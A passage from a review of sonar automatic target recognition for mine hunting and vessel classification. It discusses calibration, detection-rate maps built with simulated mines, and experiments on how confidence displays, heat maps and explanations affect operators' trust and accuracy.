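The correction leaves the contacts in the same order, so it doesn't make the software better at telling mines from rocks. If 1% of the contacts in the channel were mines, software that gave every contact a 1% chance of being a mine would be perfectly calibrated but useless to the mine hunter, who also needs the numbers to differ between mines and rocks.

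### When the seabed or the water changes

The odds calculation can correct for a change in the number of mines if nothing else changes, but it can't correct for harmless objects that look different. In the test, 6 of the 900 harmless contacts (0.7%) scored 0.96. If the vehicle moved to a rocky seabed where 5% of the harmless contacts were boulders that scored 0.96, the display would still show a 45% chance that such a contact was a mine, but the true chance would be about 10%.

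Passive sonar has the same weakness. Layers of warm and cold water bend sound, so a vessel's low tones may reach the hydrophones in one season while its propeller hiss does not. A classifier that learned from both may then give probabilities that no longer match how often it is right.

A crew would struggle to notice this from its own results. If divers inspect 20 alarms and find three mines, the true share of alarms that are mines could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. Divers also rarely inspect contacts that the software left unmarked, so most of the mines it misses go unnoticed.

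### Testing the software with simulated mines

Guerneve, Loizou and colleagues (2024), in *Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing*, get round the lack of identified contacts by adding their own. Their software, developed largely at the Edinburgh company SeeByte, works on the side-scan sonar images that an underwater vehicle has just recorded:

1. It estimates the height of the seabed at each point.
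2. It places a three-dimensional model of the target on that seabed and traces the sound rays to work out the highlight and shadow.
3. A generative adversarial network, a model trained to produce realistic images, makes the result look like the output of that particular sonar.
4. The ATR software searches the altered image, and the program records which simulated objects it found.
5. The program repeats this with objects in new random places and averages the results into a map of the chance of detection.

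In one example, the ATR software did worse over marine growth than over flat seabed, and worse at long range, where there is more shadow. Estimating the hit rate with simulated objects takes from half a second to a minute for an image of 1,000 pings, depending on the accuracy required. Using more objects makes the estimate more precise. If the software finds 8 of 20 simulated objects in an area, the estimated hit rate is 40%, give or take about 11 points. With 200 objects, the margin falls to 3 or 4 points.

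This map matters most where the software has marked nothing. The software misses one mine in ten where its hit rate is 0.90, and six in ten where it is 0.40. A display could shade the weak areas and state that the software found 8 of 20 simulated mines there. SeeByte's mission software, Neptune, instead sends the vehicle back to those areas at the end of the mission to collect more data. Guerneve and colleagues found that the result depends on the direction of view, so a complete picture needs two passes at right angles.

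Their other method shows the operator the type of seabed. A network describes patches of 3 by 3 metres, and a clustering algorithm groups similar ones. An operator then looks at typical patches from each group and names the group, for example "sand ripples" or "marine growth". In a test on six simulated seabeds, the method put 85% of patches in the right group. A display could use these names to explain a low hit rate in terms that mine hunters already use.

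The map's accuracy depends on how well the simulated mines represent real ones. If they look too much like the mines in the ATR software's training data, the hit rates will be too high. A test with fully exposed mines also doesn't measure how well the software detects half-buried ones. Guerneve and colleagues did not test whether operators made better decisions with either method.

### What an empty display means

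Someone searching for a submarine also needs to know what it means when nothing shows up. The chance of detection depends on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) and on how many false alarms the operator will accept. DOSITS's *Detection Threshold for Sonar*, a page on an educational website about underwater sound, gives an equation that links the three. For a signal whose strength fluctuates randomly, the standard form is

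P(detection) = P(false alarm)^(1 / (1 + SNR))

If the chance of a false alarm is 0.01 and the signal has nine times the power of the noise, the chance of detection is 0.63. If the crew thought there was a 10% chance that a submarine was in the area, an empty display should lower that to about 4%, not to zero.

*Uncertainty in Sonar Performance Prediction* (Bradley, 2011) points out that nobody knows the SNR with certainty. If the true value could be half or twice the estimate, the chance of detection is between 43% and 78%, and the remaining chance of a submarine is between 2% and 6%. Showing the chance of detection only as 63% would make it look more precise than it is. *Visualizing probability of detection to aid sonar operator performance* (Fletcher, Bartlett and colleagues, 2017) considers showing operators the probability of detection visually.

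### Warning that an input is unfamiliar

A classifier whose only classes are "mine" and "rock" must label a lobster trap as one or the other, perhaps with a high score. *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (2024), a survey, cites several techniques that could warn the operator.

An ensemble is a group of networks, usually with the same design, that start training from different random weights. If five networks score a contact 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 0.62. Five scores close to 0.62 could have the same average, but the wide spread here suggests that the networks learned different rules that give different results for this contact. Networks trained on the same images can all make the same mistake, so agreement doesn't prove that the input is familiar.

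Other techniques examine the inside of a single network. Some measure how far a contact's internal features lie from those of the training images. Null space analysis looks for information that the network discards, and the survey lists a 2023 paper that applies it to unknown objects in sonar target recognition. For example, a layer might only add the strength of a highlight to the strength of a shadow. A mine with values of 2 and 2 gives 4, but so does an object with a highlight of 4 and no shadow. The layer discards the difference between the two values. If this difference is always small for training images but large for a new contact, the contact is probably unfamiliar, even though its score looks normal.

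*Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment* (Schulze, Gallant and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, which developers recently added to a decision aid called Cognitive Shadow. A separate model learns from the aid's past mistakes and predicts how reliable the aid will be in a given situation. This model could catch a recurring error, such as mistaking merchant ships for fishing vessels in heavy noise, but it may not anticipate new kinds of error.

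A label may be correct despite any of these warnings. A classifier can correctly label an unusual image of a mine and mislabel a familiar-looking boulder. Subtracting a few points from the displayed probability when an input is unfamiliar would therefore be misleading. If the display instead showed a separate message, such as "unlike the training images", the mine hunter would know not to rely on the percentage at all.

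### Telling people the false-alarm rate

Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested whether it helps to tell people how often an ATR system raises false alarms. Seventy people from a Canadian university, with an average age of 20, looked for simulated mines in sonar images of the seabed. Half the images contained a mine. Each person saw 50 images without the system at two points in the session, and 100 images with it at each of two settings. The system was right 83% of the time at both settings, but made different errors:

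| Setting | False alarms | Missed mines | Alarms that were right | "No mine" results that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low false-alarm rate | 6 of 50 | 11 of 50 | 39 of 45 (87%) | 44 of 55 (80%) |
| High false-alarm rate | 12 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 45 of 57 (79%) | 38 of 43 (88%) |

The researchers told one group which setting was in use and what false-alarm rate to expect. The uninformed group became more willing to report mines at the high setting, and its average response criterion, c, fell from 1.12 to 1.01. The informed group's criterion changed little, from 1.12 to 1.09. Informed participants also trusted the system more.

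However, they were no better at telling mines from other objects. Across both groups, participants were right 81% of the time at the low setting and 82% at the high one, but 84% in the later block without the system. Sensitivity, d′, was significantly lower at the high setting than in that unaided block. The participants were novices, and an experienced mine hunter might recognise more of the system's errors.

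The informed group's steady criterion isn't clearly an improvement either. At the high setting, people should check alarms more carefully and can rely more on a "no mine" result. These changes could cancel out in the overall criterion, c, so a steady c doesn't show whether anyone made them.

The information was also wrong. Participants were told in the script to expect false alarms on 24% or 12% of trials, but those were the rates among images without a mine. The true figures for all trials were 12% and 6%. Trust rose despite the error. At the high setting, "the false-alarm rate" could mean 24% of harmless images, 12% of all images or 21% of alarms. A display should avoid the term and spell out what is being counted, for example "12 of the last 57 alarms were false".

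Knocton and colleagues suggest that future studies instead show people the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are correct. This would better test what a mine hunter needs, but only if mines were rare in the images. With a mine in half the images, the PPV was about 80% or more at both settings, which gives people little reason to doubt an alarm.

### Adding a human adviser

A 2023 experiment at the same university, Dalhousie, gave 50 students advice from both an ATR system and a supposed human teammate, whose answers the researchers had programmed. For each of 340 sonar images, participants gave a first impression, saw both pieces of advice and then gave a final answer. One group's system raised false alarms on 25% of images and missed mines on 5.6%, and the other group's system had these rates reversed. The researchers did not tell participants the error rates.

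Trust in the system fell over the session in both groups, and the type of error made no detectable difference to it. But people whose system raised fewer false alarms and missed more mines became more confident in their own ability and trusted their teammate slightly more, probably because they sometimes found a mine the system had missed, or saw their teammate find one, and took this as a sign of skill.

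The experiment's report covers trust and self-confidence but not accuracy, so it can't show whether this confidence was justified. The results do suggest that a questionnaire about the ATR system alone would miss part of a display's effect.

### Showing confidence for each image

The false-alarm rate in Knocton's experiment was the same for every image within a block, so it couldn't indicate which alarms to doubt. *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust* (Spain, 2009) tested a figure that changed from image to image, using simulated radar images of military targets rather than sonar. Spain excluded nine of the 115 students, who had always given the same answer. Of the remaining 106, 80 had an automated aid and 26 worked without one.

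Each image appeared for one second. The aid then either indicated that a target could be present, with 75%, 50% or 25% confidence, or gave no advice. The confidence levels were perfectly calibrated, so a target was present 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, respectively.

| Stated confidence | Average trust in the diagnosis (1 to 5) | "Target present" answers | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3.07 | 75% | 63% |
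| 50% | 2.57 | 54% | 48% |
| 25% | 2.49 | 36% | 36% |

Participants used the aid's confidence figure, but not in the best way. They said yes about as often as the percentage shown. Doing this at random at the 75% level gives the right answer only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Someone who ignored the pictures and always answered yes at 75% and no at 25% would have been right on three-quarters of those images.

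Many participants also took 25% to mean that the aid was poor at its job, although it was as informative as 75% because it meant there was probably no target. Spain suggests that the display could state "75% confident that no target is present" instead, but adds that people handle negative statements badly. For mines, this wording could also be dangerous. A contact with an 8% chance of being a mine would be shown as "92% confident: no mine", although 8% may be enough to justify a dive. A better message might be "8% chance of a mine, 8 times the average here".

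The description of the aid also mattered. Spain told some participants that the aid came from a top military research firm and told others that the same aid was a limited system from a small college. Participants who thought it came from the firm had a false-alarm rate of 51%, compared with 45% for the others.

### When trust rises but accuracy does not

Spain found no gain in sensitivity, with an average d′ of 0.29 with the aid and 0.31 without it. But this comparison probably can't show the benefit of a confidence figure, because Spain calculates d′ separately for each confidence level and the overall value is close to the average of these. Every image at the 75% level, for example, has the same figure, so the figure can't help anyone separate the targets from the rest. It helps when people compare a 75% image with a 25% one. Pooling the three levels, using the average answers in the table,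 gives a rough d′ of about 0.5. The aid may therefore have helped, but group averages are too crude to settle it.

The rise in the false-alarm rate is also less worrying than it looks. People should say yes more often when a target is more likely, and they will then wrongly say yes to a larger share of the non-targets. But the 75% level has few non-targets. In every 24 images, a false-alarm rate of 63% produced about four false alarms at the 75% level, while a rate of 36% produced six or seven at the 25% level.

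Trust did not track accuracy in either experiment, because the two measure different things. Knocton's participants trusted the system more after being told about its errors, but the information gave them no way to recognise an error. Spain's participants trusted the 25% message least, although answering no every time they saw it would have correctly rejected half of the non-targets on which the aid gave advice. A figure can improve accuracy only if it differs between good and bad advice and the operator knows what to do when it is low.

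### What should "uncertain" mean?

Many displays would sort contacts into three groups, with "uncertain" in the middle. An experiment by Schulze and colleagues shows how people can misuse such a category, though it used ships on a map, with no sonar or AI advice. The 35 participants, mostly students, classified 30 vessels in each 12-minute scenario. They counted warning signs among seven features, such as whether a ship's identification transmitter was on. Two signs or fewer meant "friendly", three or four meant "uncertain", and five or more meant "suspect". The features changed twice during each scenario.

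Participants classified vessels correctly about 81% of the time. Schulze and colleagues report that the uncertain category was misclassified most often, and most errors did involve it. However, participants correctly identified a smaller share of suspect vessels than of uncertain ones in three of the four scenarios, including the training one. They recognised 96% to 98% of friendly vessels, 71% to 83% of uncertain ones and only 60% to 75% of suspect ones. When they were wrong, they usually chose a less threatening class, so they labelled many suspect vessels "uncertain".

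A mine-hunting team could make a similar mistake. In the channel with 10 mines, about 46 contacts would score 0.71 and could reasonably be labelled "uncertain". Three or four of them would be mines. If the team treats "uncertain" as "probably fine", it will leave those mines in the channel.

In the experiment, "uncertain" also had an exact definition (three or four warning signs), and someone could be quite sure that it applied. On a sonar display, it could mean that the evidence fits both a mine and a rock, that the image is too poor to judge, or that the object is unlike anything in the training data. A pass from another direction may separate a mine from a rock, and a closer pass may improve a poor image, but if the object is unlike the training data, the mine hunter should disregard the label and classify the contact by eye. The display should therefore give the reason for the uncertainty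 and suggest a next step, such as "8% chance of a mine; shadow hidden by ripples; view from the north".

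## Do explanations improve operators' classifications?

The two most direct tests in sonar had opposite results. Heat maps on seabed images made operators slower and no more accurate. VINAS, a display that McCabe built from analysts' descriptions of vessel sounds, improved performance and trust. Neither result shows whether the explanation helped people notice when the model was wrong. An experiment with ordinary photographs gives some idea, because it recorded how often people accepted right and wrong labels.

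### Mine hunters with heat maps

Mine hunters are still reluctant to accept ATR software, even though it performs almost as well as human experts. *AI Explainability and Acceptance* attributes this to the complexity of the software's decisions, and describes tests of whether heat maps would help. Operators classified SAS images with different levels of assistance, from none to the software's classification with a heat map explaining it. *A Deep SAS ATR explainability framework assessment*, a conference paper on what appear to be the same tests, lists the measures: the probability of classification, the probability of a false alarm, the time taken, and the operators' opinions.

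Operators took longer with the maps and classified no better, although half of them saw some use in the maps. The abstracts of both papers don't give the number of operators, the software's error rate or how much longer the operators took, so it is unclear how large a benefit the tests could have detected.

A useful map could produce the same pattern. Suppose a mine hunter classifies 200 contacts and the software is wrong about 10 of them. The mine hunter accepts 6 of the 10 errors without maps and 3 with them. The maps halve the accepted errors but raise overall accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, a gain that variation in the mine hunter's other mistakes could easily hide. If each map takes two seconds to read, the delay adds up to nearly seven minutes and is much easier to measure. Better software leaves fewer errors to catch, but the mine hunter still spends time on every map.

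The most informative figure would therefore be the operators' accuracy, with and without a map, on the images that the software got wrong. If the maps improved accuracy on those images, a navy might accept a seven-minute delay to find three more mines, but not to avoid three unnecessary dives.

### A display in analysts' own terms

McCabe found in two experiments that VINAS increased performance and trust when people classified vessels with help from an autonomous classifier. The thesis abstract does not give the number of participants, their experience, the comparison display or the measures of performance and trust.

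How to interpret the improvement depends mainly on what the other participants saw. If they had no classifier, the classifier's label alone could have caused the improvement. If they saw the label without an explanation, then the explanation did make a difference, but it may have either helped people judge when the label was right or made them more willing to accept any label.

McCabe designed VINAS to encourage appropriate trust, meaning trust that matches how well the classifier performs, so that people would rely more on a good classifier and less on a poor one. An increase in average trust is therefore a success only if people trusted the classifier too little before.

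### When greater trust helps and when it hurts

Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This gives four possible outcomes:

| | Operator accepts the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Aid is right | Correct classification | Error that the aid could have prevented |
| Aid is wrong | Error that the operator failed to catch | Correct, if the operator's own answer is right |

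If there are only two classes, such as "mine" and "harmless", an analyst who rejects a wrong label is always left with the right one. With more classes, the analyst may be right to reject "trawler" but still choose another wrong label, such as "ferry".

In a two-class task, the operator's accuracy depends on three numbers. If the aid is right in a share r of cases, and the operator accepts a share a of its right advice and a share b of its wrong advice, then

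accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − b)

Suppose an explanation makes an aid more convincing, so the operator accepts more of its advice, right or wrong:

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Accuracy if the aid is right 80% of the time | Accuracy if the aid is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the explanation | 70% | 40% | 68% | 65% |
| With the explanation | 85% | 70% | 74% | 57.5% |

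The explanation has cut the share of wrong advice that the operator rejects from 60% to 30%. Accuracy still rises if the aid is right 80% of the time, because right advice is then four times as common as wrong advice. With these numbers, the explanation raises accuracy if the aid is right more than two-thirds of the time and lowers it if the aid is right less often.

McCabe's results could mean that VINAS helped people catch the classifier's mistakes. They could also mean that the classifier was usually right and VINAS only made people agree with it more often. In that case, VINAS could make their classifications worse in waters where the classifier performs badly.

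Accuracy also gives all errors equal weight, although a missed mine matters far more than a wasted dive. Knocton (2020), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Target Recognition System*, notes that designers typically set ATR systems to report targets readily so as not to miss any, and that the resulting false alarms tend to reduce operators' trust and reliance. An explanation that raised trust could stop mine hunters from dismissing real alarms, even if it did not help them recognise false ones.

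Another way to influence trust is through feedback meant to help people match their trust to what the automation can do. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), a study outside sonar, found that such feedback did not make people use automated advice more accurately. Greater transparency had benefits, but adding the feedback did not increase them. The study offers some support for showing operators information about the advice, but less for trying to adjust their trust directly.

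### What people do with wrong labels

Ordinary photographs are easier to study than sonar images because researchers can find plenty of participants and know what each picture shows. In *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier*, Ingram, Moreton and colleagues (2021) recruited 74 people, mostly students, through the University of Glasgow. Each person saw 160 pictures of animals, vehicles, household objects and the like, labelled by AlexNet, an early convolutional network. The researchers chose the pictures so that half the labels were wrong, and they cropped and blurred half the pictures. For each picture, participants rated their trust in the classifier and then kept its label or typed another.

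| Picture | Label | Labels accepted | Average trust (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Right | 87% | 72 |
| Clear | Wrong | 7% | 24 |
| Blurred | Right | 60% | 51 |
| Blurred | Wrong | 31% | 36 |

Participants accepted correct labels and rejected incorrect ones about 90% of the time on clear pictures, but only 64% of the time on blurred ones, where chance would give 50%. Some of the accepted labels may reflect confusion, because the researchers counted any label the participant did not overwrite as accepted, and participants could press a button to show that they didn't understand a label.

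The blurred pictures are the better comparison for sonar. Before seeing each label, participants rated how familiar they were with the contents of the picture. For blurred pictures, the average rating was 41 out of 100 when the label was right and 30 when it was wrong, so the classifier tended to make mistakes on the pictures that people found hardest to recognise. If the same holds for sonar, operators will be least able to check the model on the contacts it gets wrong.

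Ingram and colleagues also tested three ways of showing the classifier's confidence: a coloured label, a percentage, and a bar graph of the five most likely labels. Every participant used all three and a display without confidence information.

| Display | Average trust | Labels accepted | Seconds per picture | Participants' favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 44.7 | 46.2% | 16.4 | 7% |
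| Coloured label | 45.6 | 45.3% | 17.1 | 17% |
| Percentage | 47.5 | 46.2% | 18.2 | 26% |
| Bar graph | 45.3 | 47.3% | 19.2 | 50% |

Confidence information did not significantly increase trust, and the share of labels accepted hardly changed. That share alone can't show whether the displays helped, because a good display should make people accept more right labels and fewer wrong ones, and the two changes could cancel out. The researchers also checked for this pattern and found no sign that any display affected right and wrong labels differently.

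The choice of pictures may partly explain this result. The researchers deliberately chose a set in which the classifier got half the pictures wrong, so its stated confidence could have been far too high for these pictures. Confidence figures that match the classifier's actual accuracy might have helped people more.

Participants nevertheless liked the extra information. Half of them preferred the bar graph, even though it was the slowest display, and only 7% preferred the label alone. Because people can prefer a slower display, the mine hunters' mixed opinions of heat maps are weak evidence about the maps' value.

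Trust ratings were also a poor guide to what people did. Before or after the experiment, participants answered a questionnaire about their general willingness to trust machines. Those with higher scores tended to give the classifier higher trust ratings even when its label was wrong, but they accepted only slightly more correct labels and no more wrong ones. These correlations were weak, at 0.15 or less.

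### Heat maps and the feeling of understanding

The follow-up experiment tested Grad-CAM heat maps. In *Calibrating Trust Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ingram (2023) asked 49 people, again mostly students, to check the labels that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, had given to 240 everyday pictures. Each participant used four displays: the label alone, the label with confidence information, the label with a heat map, and the label with both. They used each display twice, once with a set of pictures that the classifier had labelled with 90% accuracy and once with a set that it had labelled with 60% accuracy.

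Average trust was between 63 and 66 out of 100 for all four displays, and the differences were not statistically significant. People reported understanding the classifier slightly better with the added information. They rated their understanding at an average of 71.9 with both confidence and a heat map and 68.7 with the label alone, but only the rating for the heat map on its own differed significantly from the rating for the label alone. People took longer with all three displays that had added information, averaging 20.7 seconds per picture with both kinds and 17.6 with the label alone. These times include giving the ratings, which a sonar operator would not have to do.

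The ratings of understanding may measure agreement with the classifier more than understanding. Ingram told participants to judge whether the classifier's decision made sense given what was in the picture, even if the decision was wrong. The average rating was about 81 for right labels and about 40 for wrong ones, so participants seem to have mostly felt they understood the decisions they agreed with. Operators need to understand wrong decisions at least as much as right ones.

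One trend in the trust ratings looks helpful at first. In the sets where the classifier was right only 60% of the time, trust was higher with both kinds of information than with the label alone:

| Label | Trust with the label alone | Trust with confidence and heat map | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60.1 | 64.1 | +4.1 |
| Wrong | 40.1 | 46.0 | +5.8 |

This trend narrowly missed statistical significance. Ingram suggests that a larger sample might confirm it, and that the combined display could help people using an unreliable classifier. But trust rose more for wrong labels than for right ones. If people acted on that trust, the display would make them less selective about which labels to accept. Ingram's statistical tests covered trust, understanding, workload and time, so they don't show whether people accepted more wrong labels. Participants were also supposed to rate their trust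 over the whole experiment, not for the picture in front of them, which makes the comparison between right and wrong labels less exact.

Reliability had a much larger effect than any display. When the label was right, average trust was 75.7 in the sets with 90% reliability and 62.5 in those with 60%. Participants could judge the classifier's reliability because they could recognise most of the objects themselves. Sonar operators often never learn what a contact was, so they have less chance to adjust their trust from experience. An explanation might therefore influence them more, for better or worse, than it influenced students looking at photographs.

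A more elaborate kind of explanation gave a similar result. *Evaluation of an AI System Explanation Interface* (Tittle, Niehaus and colleagues, 2019) tested CAMEL (Causal Models to Explain Learning) on a classifier that detects pedestrians in images. CAMEL represents what led to the classifier's output as a chain of causes and effects, and presents it as a narrative with several forms of illustration. In a study with 22 participants, the explanations increased trust in the system and acceptance of it, but not what the abstract calls "user system prediction accuracy".

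That phrase probably means that participants were no better at predicting what the classifier would do, including when it would fail, though it could mean that the user and the system together made no better decisions. Either way, participants accepted the classifier more readily, but that alone would be little use to a sonar operator. However, the sample was small, and Tittle and colleagues write that they need better ways to assess how users think the system works. Most of them worked for the company that developed CAMEL.

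### Why VINAS may have succeeded where heat maps failed

The heat-map tests and the VINAS experiments differed in so many ways that nobody can yet attribute their results to the type of explanation. The following reasons are hypotheses that neither project tested separately.

Analysts may be able to use named features more easily than coloured pixels. Ingram cites computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's warning that knowing where a network is active in an image doesn't tell you what it does with that area. Named features helped Mackie's operators, but a computer supplied the correct ones, whereas a classifier's explanation of its own decision may be wrong. CAMEL shows that an explanation in words can increase trust without improving people's predictions or decisions.

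The difference could also arise because operators examine images and sounds differently. A mine hunter sees the highlight and shadow together in a sonar image and can study them for as long as time allows. An analyst hears a sound only as it plays, and may miss a change in pitch while concentrating on the beat of a propeller. A display that names a feature gives the analyst something specific to listen for when replaying the recording. It may also make the analyst hear something that isn't there, as happened when Mackie's team suggested vessel types to experienced operators. If the classifier was usually right, both effects would have raised accuracy in the VINAS experiments, but only the first would help an analyst catch the classifier's mistakes.

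Participants' skill may matter too. The heat-map tests used operators, who already know how to read a shadow. If McCabe's participants had less experience, they had more to gain from seeing which features distinguish one vessel from another. Similarly, Mackie found that the tape deck of known vessels helped the weaker operators most. But beginners are less able to notice when an explanation is wrong, so a display that raises their scores may not make them safer when they use a poor classifier.

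Ingram and colleagues' results with photographs suggest that the difficulty of the image matters as well as skill. People rejected 93% of wrong labels on clear pictures, so an explanation could not have helped much. On the blurred pictures, many people could not recognise the object well enough to check anything. An explanation probably helps most with images of intermediate difficulty, when the operator is unsure but can find the evidence once they know where to look. The heat-map tests and the VINAS experiments may have contained different proportions of such cases.

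Finally, the two aids may have made different numbers or kinds of mistakes. If McCabe's classifier was right 90% of the time, someone who accepted every label would score 90% without using the explanation. If the display led people to do this, it would appear to improve both performance and trust. The mine hunters may have had less to gain from agreeing with their software, because it was only about as good as an expert. The maps could have raised their accuracy mainly by exposing the software's errors, which a heat map would rarely do if it marks the same shadow for a mine and a boulder.

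## What happens to explanations when time is short and workload is high?

Operators face a speed–accuracy trade-off. Studying a contact for longer usually makes the classification more accurate, but it delays the report and leaves less time for other contacts. The gains in accuracy also tend to shrink with time. In Mackie's study, submarine operators gained only five percentage points when they could listen for up to five minutes instead of ten seconds.

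An explanation saves time if it shows the operator where to look or does a calculation the operator would otherwise have to do, but it also takes time to read. Suppose a mine hunter has 600 contacts to classify and each explanation takes two seconds to read. Reading them all adds 20 minutes to the job. If the explanations save ten seconds of searching on one contact in five, they also save 20 minutes, so the total time is unchanged. If they save ten seconds on only one contact in twenty, the job takes 15 minutes longer than it would without them.

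When the deadline is fixed, time spent reading explanations leads to errors instead of delay. A mine hunter with two hours for the 600 contacts has 12 seconds for each, so spending two seconds on an explanation leaves ten for looking at the image. The heat maps that slowed mine hunters down without improving their classifications may have given them more to read without reducing how much they had to search.

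### A highlight and a reason

*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) compared an aid that only directs attention with one that also gives a reason. The study used ships on a simulated radar screen, not sonar, and analysed results from 126 people without naval experience. Each participant steered a ship among six others, one of them hostile. The hostile ship either hunted the participant's ship by closing in on it or shadowed it by copying its moves. About a quarter of every ship's moves were random, so participants had to make several moves and watch which ship responded. They could make between 5 and 35 moves before naming the hostile ship and its behaviour.

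Participants did eight trials alone, then sixteen with an aid, then two more alone. From the sixth move, the aid highlighted the most suspicious ship in yellow, and it was right 87% of the time. Half the participants also saw a line of text below the map giving the reason, for example that "Ship 2 has been shadowing your ship" for 13 of the last 15 moves.

The highlight helped. Participants were right 75% of the time with the aid, an improvement that Patton and colleagues put at about 25%, and they needed 15.9 moves on average instead of 20.0. Practice is an unlikely cause, because accuracy fell below its starting level when the aid disappeared. The text made little difference:

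| Measure | Highlight only | Highlight and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Moves before answering | 15.1 | 16.5 |
| Agreement with the aid | 86% | 88% |
| Agreement when the aid was wrong | 68% | 74% |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.03 | 5.49 |
| Accuracy after the aid disappeared | 39% | 50% |

Of these differences, only the one in trust was statistically significant. Accuracy with the aid did not differ significantly between the groups either.

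Patton and colleagues suggest that keeping track of six moving ships left participants too little working memory to use the text. They did not vary the workload, so the experiment can't confirm this. Participants probably did no more than skim the text. When the text first appeared, the pause before their next move rose from 1.7 to 2.3 seconds, but most people need three or four seconds to read a fifteen-word sentence.

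The text may also have been redundant. When participants picked the right ship, they also named the right behaviour 93% of the time, with or without the text. The hard part was knowing which ship to watch, and the highlight already showed them that.

A participant who happened to sail in the same direction as a patrolling ship could make that ship look like a shadower, and the text would then give an accurate count in support of the wrong answer. The text might have helped more if it had also shown the runner-up, such as "Ship 2: 9 of 15 moves; Ship 5: 8 of 15". Participants could then have seen that the evidence was close and changed course to separate the two ships. Patton and colleagues did not test such a version.

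### Fifteen seconds to find a tank

Lehman (2019), in *The Effects of Automation Transparency and Reliability on Task Shedding*, had 61 students use a joystick to keep a drifting marker on target while deciding, within 15 seconds per picture, whether pictures of terrain contained a tank. An aid recommended an answer with no explanation, two lines of explanation or four. It was right 90% of the time for half the students and 60% for the rest. Students could also shed the picture task by handing the aid all the remaining pictures in a block of five.

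The amount of explanation had no significant effect on trust or on how often students shed the task. Reliability did affect trust, which averaged 9.5 out of 12 with the more reliable aid and 6.9 with the less reliable one. Lehman suggests that the workload may have left students unable to use the explanations. One student described spending about three seconds on each quarter of the picture, which left three seconds for the joystick and the text. Twenty-two students ran out of time at least once.

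This account is plausible, but Lehman neither varied nor measured workload, and other problems with the experiment could have produced the same result. Only 26 students shed the task, so the explanations had little chance to change how often students shed it. One student wrote that shedding "felt like giving up". Most students had also read at least some of the text, since about 74% could later pick out a line that had not appeared.

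The text explanations would have helped little even with unlimited time. A typical one described traffic patterns as resembling hostile ones but did not give the tank's location, so students still had to search the whole picture. To test the effect of workload, a researcher could mark the suspected tank and compare students with and without the joystick task.

### When the explanation does the arithmetic

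Experiments with uncrewed vehicles have found clearer benefits. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft had 131 students choose between two vehicles on each of 200 missions. Students had 25 seconds to compare the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, weight each factor correctly, and adjust for conditions such as rain. An aid recommended the better vehicle 75% of the time.

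A basic display showed how much weight the aid gave each factor. A fuller one also showed the adjusted scores and the conditions behind them. A student could see if the aid's calculation left out rain that appeared on the map.

With the fuller display, students accepted correct advice more often, made correct decisions faster and rated their workload lower. They had less to calculate, even though the display showed them more. However, they were no better at rejecting wrong advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the aid.

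Sensitivity (d′) still rose, because it improves when people accept more correct advice, even if they catch no more errors. For example, if students accept 80% of correct advice and 35% of wrong advice with the basic display, their d′ is 1.23 and their overall accuracy is about 76%. If the fuller display raises their acceptance of correct advice to 87% but they still accept 35% of wrong advice, d′ rises to 1.51 and accuracy to about 82%.

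About half the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" (90%) or "somewhat" (60%) confident. Seeing this did not improve their performance overall. When the aid was less confident, students rejected more of its advice, both right and wrong, and took longer to decide.

Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, compared decisions made in 25 seconds and in 12. The shorter time reduced accuracy and increased workload. Greater transparency improved accuracy but did not reduce the harm from time pressure. An explanation can still help at 12 seconds. For example, if time pressure lowered accuracy from 76% to 70% with a basic display and from 82% to 76% with a fuller one, the fuller display would improve accuracy by six percentage points under either time limit.

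An explanation can also save time by leading operators to skip checks that a commander would want them to make. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could verify the aid's advice with a calculator, at a financial cost. Those who had more information about the aid's reasoning used the calculator less and were no more accurate. They may have treated the explanation as a check on the advice, although both came from the same aid. A mine hunter could accept a displayed shadow length of 2 metres without measuring the shadow.

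Evidence from other fields is generally more favourable than the results of the hostile-ship and tank experiments. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite several reviews, including a 2022 systematic review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, as evidence that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without slowing them down or adding to their perceived workload. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft that examined the vehicle task alongside other demands. Transparency again improved accuracy, with no difference in decision time or workload, so a second task does not always prevent people from using an explanation.

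Most of this work used students, but van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 nautical navigators to interpret information from a system for avoiding collisions and groundings (*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*). Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft list this experiment among the studies of experts that have generally supported transparency, but also cite it when advising care with urgent decisions.

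### Interruptions and spoken alerts

Operators may also be interrupted while reading an explanation. *Trust, Interruption, and Workload in Multi-AUV Control* covers a task much closer to mine hunting, in which people monitor several autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs) while classifying images. In the second part of this research, with 95 participants, performance dropped immediately after an interruption and then recovered. Trust in reliable alerts helped people stay focused but had little effect on their response times.

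Perceived workload did not affect how accurately participants classified images, so a busy operator is not necessarily less accurate. Moderate increases in effort and frustration went with better accuracy, though people who try harder may simply report more effort. Participants were more accurate in silence, and female-voice alerts distracted them. Spoken explanations would probably be even more disruptive for a sonar analyst, who needs to hear the contact.

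The researchers also compared people with a machine-learning classifier and found that its predictions aligned with faster and more accurate human responses, which they take as support for using it as a decision aid. But if the classifier and the participants both did well on the same easy images, the aid would help least on difficult images, where operators most need it.

### Automation bias and loss of vigilance

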